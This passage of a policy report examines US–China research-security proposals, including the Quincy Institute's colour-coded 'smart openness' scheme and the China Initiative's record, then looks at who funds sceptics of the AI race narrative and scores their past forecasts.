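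Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of the same model, one with answers from a leading American model and one without, and comparing their performance on ordinary and dangerous tasks. They could repeat the test with answers from an open-weight model that anyone can already download, to see how much the covert access added. Sokhansanj proposes that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation study these questions before Congress adopts stronger measures.

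Restraint writers could adopt most of this case without retracting anything they have said about lobbying. But they could not use it to argue that the theft framing is only a story companies tell, because a jury convicted Ding on evidence his lawyers had the chance to challenge.

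## The Quincy Institute's alternative for research ties with China

The Quincy Institute has proposed a way for universities, rather than AI companies, to protect sensitive knowledge from China. Wagner and Simon (2026), in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*, want American scientists to sort every field of research by risk, so that researchers know which joint work is safe. Caroline Wagner, of Ohio State University, studies how scientists collaborate across borders, and Denis Simon has studied Chinese technology strategy for more than four decades. They complain that Washington is cutting scientific ties in a debate where "the costs of engagement are dramatized and the costs of isolation are ignored." Their "smart openness" would set conditions on collaboration instead of ruling it out, as Werner's proposals would for Chinese investment.

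### The China Initiative

In *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, a paper for the institute, Simon and Wagner (2025) criticize the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in late 2018 to counter economic espionage. They call it the most visible expression of Washington's new suspicion and object that investigators concentrated on universities and often pursued minor paperwork errors instead of theft.

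The case counts support them on universities. Prosecutors had brought 61 cases by January 2021, according to an analysis by the lawyer Peter Toren that ASBMB, a society of biochemists, reported. Nine of the people charged were professors or researchers. None of the nine was charged with economic espionage, and most were accused of grant fraud or of making false statements to investigators. Han, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, writes that prosecutors charged about two dozen academics over the whole initiative. Prosecutors dropped eight cases against Chinese-born researchers within a year, according to CBS News' *Justice Department drops China spy initiative as past target speaks out*. One was against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who was accused of hiding Chinese ties in a grant application and spent nearly a year on leave.

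Other cases failed after a verdict. A jury convicted Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas who had not disclosed his part-time job at a Chinese university. *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down* (Thomas 2022) reports that the judge acquitted Tao of fraud because prosecutors could not show a scheme to cheat the funding agencies or the university. An appeals court threw out his last remaining conviction in July 2024, almost five years after his arrest.

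But the initiative also led to guilty verdicts in clear cases of economic espionage, according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022). Most of the cases Toren counted did not involve academics, so the failure of the academic cases is not evidence that the others were weak.

Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's National Security Division, ended the initiative in February 2022. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said that grouping cases by country had helped create "a harmful perception" that prosecutors applied a lower standard to conduct linked to China. He maintained that genuine security concerns had driven the prosecutions, and promised to keep pursuing Chinese espionage. For academic cases, his division would now ask whether the researcher meant to deceive and whether national or economic security was at stake. Two years later,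 prosecutors indicted Linwei Ding, the Google employee, with no special programme for China in place.

### The decline in joint research

American and Chinese scientists published about 55,000 joint papers in 2017 and about 45,000 in 2022, according to National Science Foundation figures that Simon and Wagner cite. Americans did not turn away from foreign colleagues in general. Between 2017 and 2024, American papers with co-authors in the European Union rose by 21 percent, and those with Indian co-authors nearly doubled. Scientific American reports that between 2017 and 2023, China's share of papers written with Americans fell more than its share with any other country in the analysis.

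The April brief says an exclusive focus on security "has driven a stark decline" in cooperation. Wagner (2026) was more cautious a month later in *The Securitization of Science*, which examines the share of Chinese papers with co-authors from any foreign country. That share fell in every field after 2018, largely because Chinese scientists published so many more papers without foreign co-authors. It fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points in fields with military uses, such as computer science and engineering, but by 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology and nursing. If security policy had caused the decline, one would expect the opposite pattern. Wagner concludes that she can't attribute the change to any particular policy from her data.

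American policy could still be part of the explanation. Growth in China's own output can shrink the share of its papers written with Americans, but it can't reduce their number. Chinese computer scientists may also have replaced American partners with European ones. Research Information's *China “reshaping global research networks”* reports that China's collaboration with the United States has declined since 2019 while its links with the European Union have strengthened. Other possible causes include the pandemic, American visa rules and Beijing's push for self-reliance.

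In AI, US–China collaboration was falling behind expected levels long before the China Initiative. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, compared the number of joint papers each year with the number expected in a random network where each country kept its total amount of foreign collaboration. From the 2000s to 2021, when the collaboration data end, the number of US–China papers rose, but it fell further and further below that benchmark. For later years, *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in the international share of machine-learning research between 2020 and 2024 to less collaboration between American and Chinese researchers.

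Simon and Wagner report that joint work on "advanced neural network applications" fell 54 percent over ten years, and they take this as a sign of deliberate decoupling in sensitive fields. But their list of steep declines also includes topic modelling (an older technique for sorting documents by subject) and a water treatment method. Neither is an obvious security concern, and researchers may simply have lost interest in some of these topics.

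### What isolation costs

Simon and Wagner mostly cite past successes of cooperation as evidence of the harm isolation would do. Joint work on folic acid in the 1990s helped reduce birth defects around the world, and cooperation on earthquakes improved warning systems. They also cite a 2020 analysis by the US patent office, which found that nearly one in five American patents in AI and biomedicine had a Chinese-born co-author. These examples show that the United States has benefited, but not how much it loses when a typical project ends. *The Trap of Securitizing Science*, Wagner's earlier essay with Tommy Shih, reports that scientists cite joint US–China papers more than papers by either country alone. That may be partly because stronger researchers attract foreign partners more easily.

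They also argue that Americans who stop working with Chinese scientists will be slower to notice Chinese advances. This is persuasive for chemistry, where Chinese institutions hold the top ten places in the Nature Index, a ranking based on papers in leading journals. It is less persuasive for AI, because Americans can test China's open-weight models without a joint project.

### How the rule works

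Wagner and Simon take three questions from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. The first is what kind of harm joint research could do, such as giving a rival a military capability or causing economic loss. The second is how likely the harm is, which depends partly on whether foreign spies are targeting the field. The third is how severe and how reversible the harm would be.

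A field is green if all three ratings are low, and scientists in it may work with anyone. It is yellow if at least one rating is elevated. It is red if two or more are high, or if the consequences would be catastrophic, however unlikely. Red research is classified or open only to Americans. Scientific societies would set up expert panels to revise the list and review it every year. Officials could supply information about threats but would not decide a field's color.

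The yellow category is the main innovation. Wagner and Simon say that research today is either classified or nominally open, and that scientists who do open work with Chinese colleagues can't predict whether they will come under political attack. In yellow fields, a university's research security officer would consult government agencies and judge each project by standard criteria.

The rule has two gaps. Wagner and Simon do not say where "low" ends and "elevated" or "high" begins, and because the kind of harm is not an amount, panels would first have to decide which kinds count as high. More seriously, none of the three ratings measures what the United States would gain from working with China. The brief cites these benefits as reasons for opening particular fields, but the formula that decides the colour leaves them out. A panel that followed the formula strictly could ignore the harms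 of isolation, as Wagner and Simon accuse Washington of doing.

### Where AI falls

Wagner and Simon provisionally put AI and machine learning in red, as one of seven "boundary" fields that experts should divide further. Their suggestions for dividing it and their ratings of related fields follow.

| Research area | Proposed colour | Conditions or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning theory and natural language processing | Red for now | Might become yellow or green |
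| Computer vision | Red for now | Yellow in the discussion guide, but "high-consequence" in the main table |
| Autonomous decision systems | Red for now | Yellow in the discussion guide |
| Autonomous targeting and other military AI | Red | Americans only |
| Offensive hacking tools | Red | Americans only |
| Defensive cybersecurity and civilian robotics | Yellow | Registered work with allies |
| Applied data science and supercomputing algorithms | Yellow | Case-by-case review |
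| Theoretical statistics | Green | Open to all |

Wagner and Simon say that existing government lists largely define the red category. AI is on both of the main current lists, the White House's 18 critical technologies and the Pentagon's six. But the White House list also covers advanced materials, telecommunications and civilian robotics, which they classify as yellow. Being on that list therefore does not by itself make a field red, and they do not explain why AI as a whole needs stricter treatment than robotics.

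Relying on such lists is also an odd choice for a restraint think tank. If officials exaggerate the danger from Chinese AI, as other critics argue, their lists will probably be too long. Wagner and Simon quote government auditors who found in 2006 that an older Pentagon list was "of limited value" because it was largely out of date.

### An invented project

Suppose an American university and a Chinese one want to shrink language models to run on cheap phones. They plan to distil an open-weight model whose licence allows it and to publish everything they learn. Wagner and Simon's rule applies to fields, but officers judging individual projects in yellow fields could use the same three ratings. Each row below changes one rating from the row above.

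| What the officer knows (invented) | Kind of harm | Likelihood | Consequences | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partners work only on phones and publish everything | Low | Low | Low | Green |
| The Chinese laboratory also works for the armed forces | Low | Elevated | Low | Yellow |
| The method would also suit small military drones | High | Elevated | Low | Yellow |
| The laboratory has passed similar work to a drone maker | High | High | Low | Red |

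The project would also be red if the small model could help someone cause a pandemic, even if misuse was very unlikely, because catastrophic consequences alone are enough to make a project red.

In the third version, two ratings are above low but only one is high, so the rule makes it yellow. But Wagner and Simon justify putting AI in red partly by saying that "two or more risk dimensions" are elevated. That looser test would make the third version red. The brief uses both "elevated" and "high", and the choice between them would decide many real cases.

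If universities adopted the classification unchanged, even the phone project would be red, because language models are AI and AI is provisionally red. The American university could not do the work with a Canadian partner either. That would be stricter than the current policy Wagner and Simon criticise, under which such unclassified work is at least nominally open. They call the classification a working hypothesis and clearly expect experts to move parts of AI out of red, but AI research would become more open only after the experts had done so.

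### Whether yellow includes China

Wagner and Simon first define yellow as "allied collaboration only", for example with the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On the next page they say that the United States should actively work with the leading country in a field, including China. The second version of the phone project could not go ahead under the first definition, but it might under the other if the researchers could show that China led in making models smaller.

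The appendix resolves part of this contradiction. Of its 22 yellow entries, 11 limit work to registered projects with allies, while the other 11 recommend case-by-case scrutiny, which could allow a Chinese partner. But the principle of working with the leader fails in applied sciences, where China's lead is greatest. Chinese institutions hold all of the top 30 places, yet Wagner and Simon provisionally rate the whole category red.

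Research would also leak from a tier limited to allies. Wonkhe's *Are we reducing research security risk, or just shifting it around?* warns that a hostile actor can avoid strict checks in one country by finding a more permissive partner in another. Such partners exist in AI, where Gallo and colleagues found that Canada, France and Japan have been building closer research ties with both the United States and China. A Canadian team could work with Americans on one project and with Chinese colleagues on the next.

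Wagner and Simon want to keep the registry's records from becoming a tool for surveillance or enforcement, and suggest that a third party might run it. But their appendix names the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, as a possible registrar. Scientists who remember the China Initiative may hesitate to report their Chinese partners to the department.

Researchers could also describe their work in safer terms. Wagner compared several thousand computer science papers from Chinese institutions, published before and after 2018. The word "jamming" became about half as common in these papers but almost five times as common in the field worldwide. She sees this as a sign that authors were avoiding sensitive language. However, use of "drone" rose much faster in the Chinese papers than elsewhere, so they were not avoiding all of it. Her samples are small and the results preliminary,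 but some relabelling is likely under a scheme that depends on what scientists call their field.

### What the scheme leaves out at AI companies

The colour ratings show scientists which partners are acceptable, but they do not help a company stop an employee from copying chip designs, a hacker from taking model weights or a customer from distilling a model through false accounts. A company would presumably rate its best model's weights red, but it already has no intention of sharing them.

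Wagner and Simon do not claim to solve that problem. Their guidelines are voluntary and rely on scientific societies and university officers, who have no authority over Google or Anthropic. The guidelines might help where company researchers publish with university colleagues, or where professors also work for companies. Companies build the most advanced American models, so other policies would have to cover the most valuable AI knowledge even if smart openness worked perfectly.

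### The case for stricter research security

Supporters of smart openness accept that some controls are necessary. A March 2026 brief by Simon for the Quincy Institute calls theft of intellectual property and illicit technology transfer "real concerns". In a 2024 report that Simon and Wagner quote, the House select committee on China goes much further, describing academic cooperation as cover for "a sophisticated system for transferring critical U.S. technologies and expertise". The committee built its case on six universities, so its evidence can establish that such transfers happen but not how common they are.

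The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, says it contacted research institutions about 263 cases of suspected foreign interference. More than half of the scientists lost their place on its grants, and the government recovered or arranged to recover $35.4 million in 50 cases, according to NIH (2024). That averages about $700,000 a case, which suggests that the problem went beyond careless paperwork. But a university may repay a large grant over an undisclosed job even if nobody stole anything, and some universities may have removed scientists for fear of losing NIH money. The agency lists only three convictions and two further indictments.

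Walker-Munro (2026), who writes on research security, also uses the phrase "smart openness", but wants universities to treat espionage as a strategic priority. He cites the case of Yunhai Li, a researcher at a Texas cancer centre who pleaded guilty in March 2026 after officers caught him at an airport with nearly 90 gigabytes of unpublished research and medical data. A version of the argument in QS Insights proposes rules modelled on those against money laundering. Countries would share common standards, evaluate one another and face consequences for weak protection.

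Li's case shows a weakness in any scheme that rates research by field. Cancer research has little military use, but unpublished results can be valuable in any field. Li already worked inside the American institution, so neither a green nor a red rating would have stopped him from copying the files, though controls on who can download data might have.

Close to 70 percent of countries with research security initiatives have developed targeted strategies, regulations or similar tools, according to the OECD's *Why research security is back on policy agendas* (2025). Canada requires researchers who want public money for work in a sensitive field to attest that they have no ties to organisations on a government list, all of them in Russia, China or Iran, according to Axios' *A new world for science research security* (2024). This rule is stricter than smart openness in one respect. It is also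 simpler to apply, because a scientist can check a name on a list much more easily than rate the likelihood of harm, but it doesn't cover laboratories that the government has overlooked.

Canadian universities still use judgement in cases the list does not settle. Paul Jarrett, who runs the University of Toronto's research security programme, says in DAAD's *Research Security* that his office explains the risks to researchers but has no power to decide for them. In grey areas, the answer is often "a mitigated yes, not a flat no." American universities could likewise combine a published list of barred institutions with advice on everything else, without first having to agree on a colour for every field of science.

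## Funding, missions and beliefs behind the scepticism

The critics ask who gains when Americans fear Chinese AI, and readers can ask the same kind of question about the critics. The answers can help readers see which mistakes each group is likely to make and where its work needs checking. They don't show whether the critics are right, just as Palantir's contracts don't show whether its chief executive is.

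### The Quincy Institute

Quincy holds that trying to dominate the world through coercive force is "neither possible nor desirable", as stated at the end of Werner's policy note. Trita Parsi, Stephen Wertheim, Eli Clifton, Suzanne DiMaggio and Andrew Bacevich founded the institute in 2019, according to Wikipedia's *Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft*. In *Letter from our Emeritus Chairman*, Bacevich recalls serving in Vietnam as a young army lieutenant and says that the United States has seemed to be almost continually at war or issuing threats ever since. He counts the growing calls for a Cold War with China among the challenges to peace.

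The founders wanted a coalition of left and right. Parsi calls the idea "transpartisanship", which The New Republic explains as two sides that disagree about most things working together where they already agree, without either compromising. Kinzer (2019) writes in *In an Astonishing Turn, George Soros and Charles Koch Team Up* that the two men agreed America should end its "forever war". People who set up an organisation around a shared conclusion will probably find it hard to publish the opposite one, whoever funds the organisation.

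Soros and Koch each gave the Quincy Institute $500,000 at the start, according to *Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, which the conservative Capital Research Center runs. Journalists still described the two men as the main funders in 2022. The institute has since found other large donors, as its donor lists and audited *Financial Statements* (2025) show. The last column below covers restricted grants, which a donor gives for a particular purpose or period.

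| Donor | January 2022 list | 2024 list | Restricted grants spent, 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koch organisations | $500,000 or more | $500,000 or more | $1,000,000 |
| Soros's Open Society organisations | $500,000 or more | $100,000 to $249,999 | $500,000 |
| Shagbark Hickory Fund | $250,000 to $499,999 | Not listed | $1,383,284 |
| Michael Zak, a board member | $250,000 to $499,999 | $250,000 to $499,999 | $1,100,000 |
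| Carnegie Corporation | $100,000 to $249,999 | $250,000 to $499,999 | $880,348 |
| Rockefeller Brothers Fund | $250,000 to $499,999 | $250,000 to $499,999 | $520,833 |
| Ford Foundation | $100,000 to $249,999 | $250,000 to $499,999 | $423,333 |
| Lorien Fund | Not listed | $500,000 or more | None |
| Peaceshares Fund | Not listed | $500,000 or more | None |

The first column comes from the Quincy Institute's *Our Financial Supporters* (2022) and the second from its *Annual Report 2025* (2025). The 2022 list may cover more than one year, so the bands are only a rough guide to change. Restricted grants from the Koch and Soros organisations paid for about 11 percent of the $13.5 million that Quincy spent in 2023 and 2024. Unrestricted gifts would raise that share, but Koch and Soros probably no longer provide most of the money. Open Society is not on the current list on the institute's website.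 Ford has become more important, and in May 2025 it approved another $550,000 over two years, according to the Ford Foundation's *Quincy Institute For Responsible Statecraft*.

The largest source of restricted money was the Shagbark Hickory Fund, which had a further $1.53 million waiting to be spent at the end of 2024. It and the Lorien Fund are accounts at Fidelity Charitable, a charity that lets people put money aside and recommend later who should receive it. Quincy publishes the names of both accounts, but readers can't tell from them who the donors are. This gap is awkward because Quincy campaigns for openness about think tank funding.

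Several people who oversee the institute also finance it. The unpaid board includes Zak, Katrina vanden Heuvel and Francis Najafi, whose Pivotal Foundation gives at least $250,000. The chairman, Stephen Heintz, also runs the Rockefeller Brothers Fund. Such arrangements are common at charities, but they make it unlikely that the board would welcome a change of mission. The staff have also built careers on advocating restraint. Parsi and the chief executive, Lora Lumpe, each earned about $287,000 in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Quincy Institute For Responsible Statecraft*.

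One of the Quincy Institute's donors has a commercial reason to want good relations with China. The foundation of East West Bank, a Californian bank that serves companies doing business between the United States and China, gave the institute between $50,000 and $99,999 in 2024. Readers should know about the gift, by the standard that critics apply to Palantir. But it was less than 2 percent of Quincy's income that year, too little to explain the institute's views on China.

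Quincy's conflict-of-interest policy is stricter than most of the arrangements its writers criticise. The institute names every donor of $5,000 or more and takes no money from foreign governments, though staff may accept in-kind help to attend conferences if managers approve. It reported no income from weapons contractors or the US government in 2024. Staff must disclose possible conflicts in everything they publish. Outside authors must disclose funding from any government that might benefit from their recommendations, but this rule doesn't mention companies. An outside writer who advised Nvidia and argued for selling more chips to China might therefore not have to disclose the Nvidia work, though there is no sign that this has happened.

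### The AI Now Institute

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded AI Now at New York University in 2017, after a symposium hosted by the Obama White House, according to Employbl's *AI Now Institute Funding & Investors*. Crawford worked at Microsoft Research and Whittaker at Google, where she helped organise protests against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Whittaker's suspicion of military AI therefore began with her own employer's business rather than with China.

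The AI Now Institute's early supporters included Microsoft Research and DeepMind, according to InfluenceWatch. The institute has been independent of New York University since mid-2022 and no longer accepts corporate money. In June 2024 its funders were the Ford and Mozilla foundations, George Soros's Open Society, and two organisations founded by Pierre Omidyar of eBay, Luminate and the Omidyar Network. Foundation money can still come with a commercial interest. The Mozilla Foundation, for example, owns the company that makes Firefox, which competes with Google's browser.

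Ford and Open Society have supported both AI Now and Quincy. This may help explain why a technology watchdog and a foreign policy institute make such similar arguments about the race with China. The foundations may also have picked two groups they already agreed with. AI Now says its funders mostly support its general goals and do not influence its findings.

AI Now's central concern is corporate power. It objects that a few companies are accumulating power and collecting personal data almost without limit, while the public can do little to hold them to account. On a Ford Foundation page about its grantees, AI Now's co-director Sarah Myers West argues that a handful of companies have enormous economic and political power because they hold the data and computing power that AI requires.

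The AI Now Institute also lists "advance narratives" among its methods. Many research groups campaign as well, so this isn't improper. But since the institute promotes its own account of AI, it can't fault technology companies merely for promoting theirs, and has to show that their account is false or harmful.

### CODEPINK and the Singham network

CODEPINK's co-founder Jodie Evans married Neville Roy Singham in 2017. Singham had founded the software consultancy Thoughtworks, which he sold for $785 million, according to LittleSis' *Neville Singham*. *A Global Web of Chinese Propaganda Leads to a U.S. Tech Mogul* (Hvistendahl, Fahrenthold and colleagues, The New York Times, August 2023) reported that Singham worked closely with the Chinese government's media and financed its propaganda worldwide. It traced the money through American nonprofits that had received at least $275 million in donations.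 It also reported that about a quarter of CODEPINK's donations since 2017, more than $1.4 million, had come from two groups linked to Singham.

Evans told the newspaper that CODEPINK had never taken money from any government, and denied following the direction of her husband, a political party or any government. The media watchdog FAIR (2023) accused the Times of McCarthyism and objected to its portrayal of Singham and the activist groups he funds as shady agents of China. The GWU Program on Extremism cites a July 2024 letter about Singham and foreign influence from Senators Marco Rubio and Lindsey Graham to the attorney general, but that letter is a request rather than a finding.

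| What the reporting documents | What some people infer | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Evans married Singham in 2017 | CODEPINK softened its line on China because of him | Internal records of why the line changed |
| Groups linked to Singham provided about a quarter of donations | Singham decides what CODEPINK says | Conditions on the gifts |
| Singham works closely with Chinese state media | Beijing directs CODEPINK | Instructions or payments from officials |
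| CODEPINK and Chinese state media both criticise American AI | They are running a joint campaign | Evidence of contact about AI |

The timing supports the inference in the first row. According to the China Media Project, CODEPINK openly criticised China's human rights record before 2017 and has since moderated that criticism. Readers have good reason to check CODEPINK's claims about China with particular care. But the group already opposed American wars, and American hostility to China also grew sharply after 2017, so an anti-war group might have changed its emphasis anyway.

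In 2026 people who oppose data centres faced the same accusation. WHMI, a Michigan radio station, described a report alleging that Singham's network had spent nearly five years producing material against American AI infrastructure, laboratories and export controls. Chinese state media warn Americans about data centres while the Chinese state pays up to half the energy costs of its own, and the report treats this inconsistency as proof of an operation. It shows that Chinese propagandists are hypocritical, but not that American campaigners take orders from them.

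The campaigners also have plenty of local support. In a May Gallup survey, 71 percent of Americans opposed building data centres in their communities, and critics complained about electricity bills, water and noise, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). One of the people asking Congress to investigate foreign interference runs a group that opposes regulating data centres. The industry's allies also fund messaging. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to cast China as a technological threat.

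### How commitments could shape the conclusions

A group's beliefs can affect its work without anyone writing anything false, starting with the choice of question. In its 2023 text on the AI race, the AI Now Institute set out to identify the loudest proponents of the race story and the interests behind them. A researcher who asks that will collect lobbying papers and probably find lobbying, but will have no reason to look into stolen chip designs. AI Now's staff now includes a fellow for economic and national security and an adviser on geopolitics, so its silence about theft looks more like a choice of priorities than a lack of expertise.

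Quincy's accounts similarly describe an East Asia programme that studies "the size and nature of the challenge" from China and North Korea, an open question, while promoting an alternative to American dominance in the region, which assumes the answer. The programme cost $394,175 in 2024, about 5 percent of the institute's spending, and none of Quincy's ten programmes was devoted to AI. Quincy's writers mostly come to AI from foreign policy, which may explain why they know more about the history of arms races than about methods of distillation.

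Beliefs also affect who bears the burden of proof. Werner complains that Washington once restricted trade with China only after failing to reduce a risk in other ways, and now adds restrictions without trying anything else first. He thinks officials who want a restriction should have to show that milder measures won't work. This is sensible for a battery factory, which the government can close if its owners break the rules, but riskier for model weights, because nobody can take back a copied file after a milder measure fails. People who warn about China often put the burden of proof on the other side, as Perle did when he advised building up arms when in doubt.

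The clearest case of missing evidence is an article by Russell of CODEPINK. She argues that China is not a military threat because it has not been involved in a conflict for nearly fifty years. This omits a deadly naval clash with Vietnam in 1988 and the fighting on the Indian border in 2020 that killed at least 20 Indian soldiers. Her article also does not mention Taiwan, the most likely cause of a war between China and the United States. Russell rejects speculation about what China might do, yet says that the United States is preparing for a war it will try to start if all else fails. Her claims about both governments' intentions need the same kind of evidence.

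Finally, people who agree on the facts can still differ over which harms to count. The only danger Werner calls "genuine" in his reply to objections is that American leaders might again put business ahead of workers, communities and the environment. He accepts security safeguards but does not say what harm weak ones could do. AI Now might give little weight to a theft whose main victim is a company it already considers too powerful.

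Suppose a restriction costing $1 billion would prevent a theft costing $5 billion (both figures are invented). The restriction is worthwhile if the chance of the theft is above 20%. Someone who counts only $2 billion of the loss, because the rest falls on a rich company's shareholders, would want the restriction only if the chance were above 50%. Someone who counts the whole loss but adds $1 billion to the restriction's cost for the damage to relations with China would put the threshold at 40%. If the chance is 30%, both of these people would oppose a restriction that a security official would support, even though none of the three is wrong about China.

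### Findings that go against the expected line

Some of the critics' work is awkward for their donors or missions, which it wouldn't be if these dictated the results. The guidelines that Wagner and Simon wrote for Quincy put all of AI among the closed research fields for now, which is stricter than the policy they criticise. A wish to seem reasonable to officials could explain that, but not Wagner's paper the following month, which weakened the Quincy brief's claim that security policy had driven the decline in scientific cooperation.

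Quincy also publishes work that its donors might dislike. The Koch network's Stand Together Trust is among its largest supporters, and Kinzer describes the Koch brothers as right-wingers who want to cut taxes and dismantle government. Yet Werner wants the government to design an industrial policy and to seek union neutrality agreements from Chinese investors, proposals that foundations on the left would probably like better. The donors share a belief in restraint but disagree about so much else that no single donor's views can explain everything Quincy publishes, so a reader can learn less from its funding than from its mission.

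Responsible Statecraft's criticism of Meta for releasing its models openly is a weaker example, because it also suits a publication that distrusts large technology companies. Still, a magazine that only wanted to play down the danger from China would have little reason to worry about who downloads American models. AI Now's July 2026 paper on tricking AI agents into running malicious code is similar. It shows that the institute takes some security problems seriously, and its own technical staff demonstrated the flaw. But the paper also supports the institute's usual argument that companies sell unsafe products, so it was easy for AI Now to publish.

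The most public disagreement at Quincy was about Ukraine. In July 2022 Joe Cirincione, a nuclear policy expert who had helped raise the institute's early money, resigned as a fellow. He said Quincy's experts ignored the horrors of Russia's invasion and criticised mainly the United States, NATO and Ukraine, according to Mother Jones' *America’s Top Anti-War Think Tank Is Fracturing Over Ukraine* (2022). Paul Eaton, a retired general, had left the board days earlier for similar reasons. Parsi called the criticism false and said colleagues had encouraged Cirincione to disagree in public, but he wanted the whole institute to adopt his position. Robert Wright, a friend of Cirincione's, called some of Cirincione's descriptions of Quincy's views seriously misleading in Nonzero's *Anti-war think tank attacked*.

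The resignations show that people at Quincy disagreed, but also that two of the dissenters ended up outside the institute. Cirincione told The New Republic that the restraint coalition had set up litmus tests for membership. Parsi replied that no donors had backed off. The donor lists are consistent with this for at least one donor, the Ploughshares Fund, which Cirincione used to run and which still gave between $50,000 and $99,999 in 2024. Cirincione's complaint matters for the debate about China because it concerns a habit of explaining a rival's conduct mainly as a response to American policy, which could also lead Quincy's writers to underestimate what Chinese leaders want for reasons of their own. The New Republic reported that members of the coalition also disagreed about how to deal with China, so the institute's position is not the only one compatible with restraint.

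### Who funds the warnings about China

Quincy built the Think Tank Funding Tracker to ask these questions about its opponents. The tracker records what the 50 leading American think tanks received over five years from foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors. When launching it, the Quincy Institute (2025) complained that journalists rarely mention analysts' possible conflicts of interest and that think tank staff rarely disclose them when they testify to Congress.

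The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* reports that Pentagon contractors gave the 50 think tanks in the tracker nearly $35 million. The Atlantic Council received about $10 million of this, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which warns that Chinese distillation threatens national security, received more than $6 million. The real totals are probably higher, because many think tanks disclose only ranges and the tracker uses the minimum, according to the Quincy Institute's *All Donors*. Quincy rated only nine of the 50 fully transparent.

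Quincy has an interest in how the tracker counts money. The tracker covers three kinds of donor, and Quincy accepts money from none of them. It leaves out private foundations and rich individuals, who pay for nearly all of Quincy's work. It also leaves out technology companies unless they are Pentagon contractors, which is a serious gap for anyone studying who pays for commentary on AI. These choices don't make the figures wrong. Money from a weapons maker probably creates a more direct conflict of interest than money from a foundation, since the weapons maker can sell more if the think tank's advice is followed.

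Defence money does not dictate everything a think tank publishes either. In 2022 Emma Ashford of the Atlantic Council argued against letting Finland and Sweden join NATO. According to Guyer, a journalist at Vox, the Swedish foreign ministry had recently given the council more than $250,000 and the Finnish defence ministry more than $100,000. Koch's network funded the programme Ashford worked for, and Guyer presents her article as a sign of the programme's "tenuous fit" with the council, much as Cirincione fitted poorly at Quincy. On AI, CNAS accepted that distillation has legitimate uses, which a think tank writing only for its donors could have left out.

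The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) depends much more on one person, its founder Eric Schmidt, who has provided much of its money. He also took part in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, though he may no longer own a stake. SCSP's October 2026 study of distillation relied heavily on Anthropic's figures, so readers should know about Schmidt's ties to both organizations. But SCSP was open about the limits of those figures, so its dependence on Schmidt is a reason to check the study's recommendations more than its findings.

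Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded work on both sides of the argument. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz backs the foundation, which focuses on global catastrophic risks. It funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and RAND, research organisations that helped shape the Biden administration's strategy to restrict China's access to chips, according to Transformer. It also funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Moskovitz invested in the same Anthropic funding round as Schmidt, and the foundation's founder joined Anthropic's staff in 2025.

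Yet Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which published the most detailed attack on the race story, and it supports the centre that employs the article's author. The article discloses both facts. The foundation probably would not have paid for an investigation that lists its own grants and its links to Anthropic if it controlled what its grantees wrote. The two sets of grants may also be less contradictory than they look. Someone who fears a catastrophe from advanced AI could want both to keep chips from China and to stop American companies from racing, because each might slow the most dangerous development. Such a funder would have less reason to support work concluding that AI is overrated, as Khlaaf suspects, or that the United States should build as fast as it can.

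## How the critics' forecasts about US policy and AI technology turned out

A group's funding and beliefs can suggest where its work might go wrong, but its forecasts are a better check because many can now be compared with what happened, without guessing at motives.

### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast fairly requires a dated text, the author's own words, and a test of what would count as right or wrong. The possible ratings are borne out, partly borne out, wrong and untestable. If an author gave a reason for expecting an event and it happened for a different reason, the forecast is only partly borne out.

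Many of the critics' statements assess the situation at the time, so it would be unfair to score them as forecasts. In 2024, for example, the Responsible Statecraft contributor wrote that talk of a race had "already resulted in a near total block" on meaningful federal legislation. A law passed in 2026 would not make that claim about 2024 false.

The same article does contain a forecast, as does the AI Now Institute's 2023 text on the race. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, June 3, 2025), the AI Now report that includes the chapter *AI Arms Race 2.0*, contains several more. The last forecast in the table comes from the institute's July 2026 research on AI agents.

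| Date | Forecast | What would bear it out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Strategic status would "eventually protect these companies from structural regulation" | Leading firms avoid a break-up because of rivalry with China | Partly borne out |
| 2024 | AI regulation "will likely face greater resistance over time" | More companies oppose new rules, because they gain from having few | Partly borne out |
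| June 2025 | Government support for the industry is "poised to rapidly accelerate under Trump" | More public money, contracts and legal help than before | Borne out |
| June 2025 | Washington is "likely to expect the industry to act" more in the state's interest | The government makes a company give up something it wants | Borne out |
| June 2025 | No profitable uses of AI "are even on the horizon" | Leading developers go on losing money for years | Wrong |
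| June 2025 | AI "cannot, in fact, create" | No model produces an important new result | Wrong |
| July 2026 | Flaws in AI agents "cannot be remediated at the model level" | Several years pass without a fix | Untestable so far |

These results don't give a reliable success rate for the critics, because six of the seven forecasts come from one organisation and some were much easier than others. In June 2025, for example, anyone who assumed current trends would continue would also have predicted more government support for AI.

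### Whether the race would block regulation

In 2025 the critics' expectations about regulation looked right. President Trump's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for removing rules that slowed the industry and for federal agencies to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend AI money. Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The political group Leading the Future was raising money for candidates who favoured the industry.

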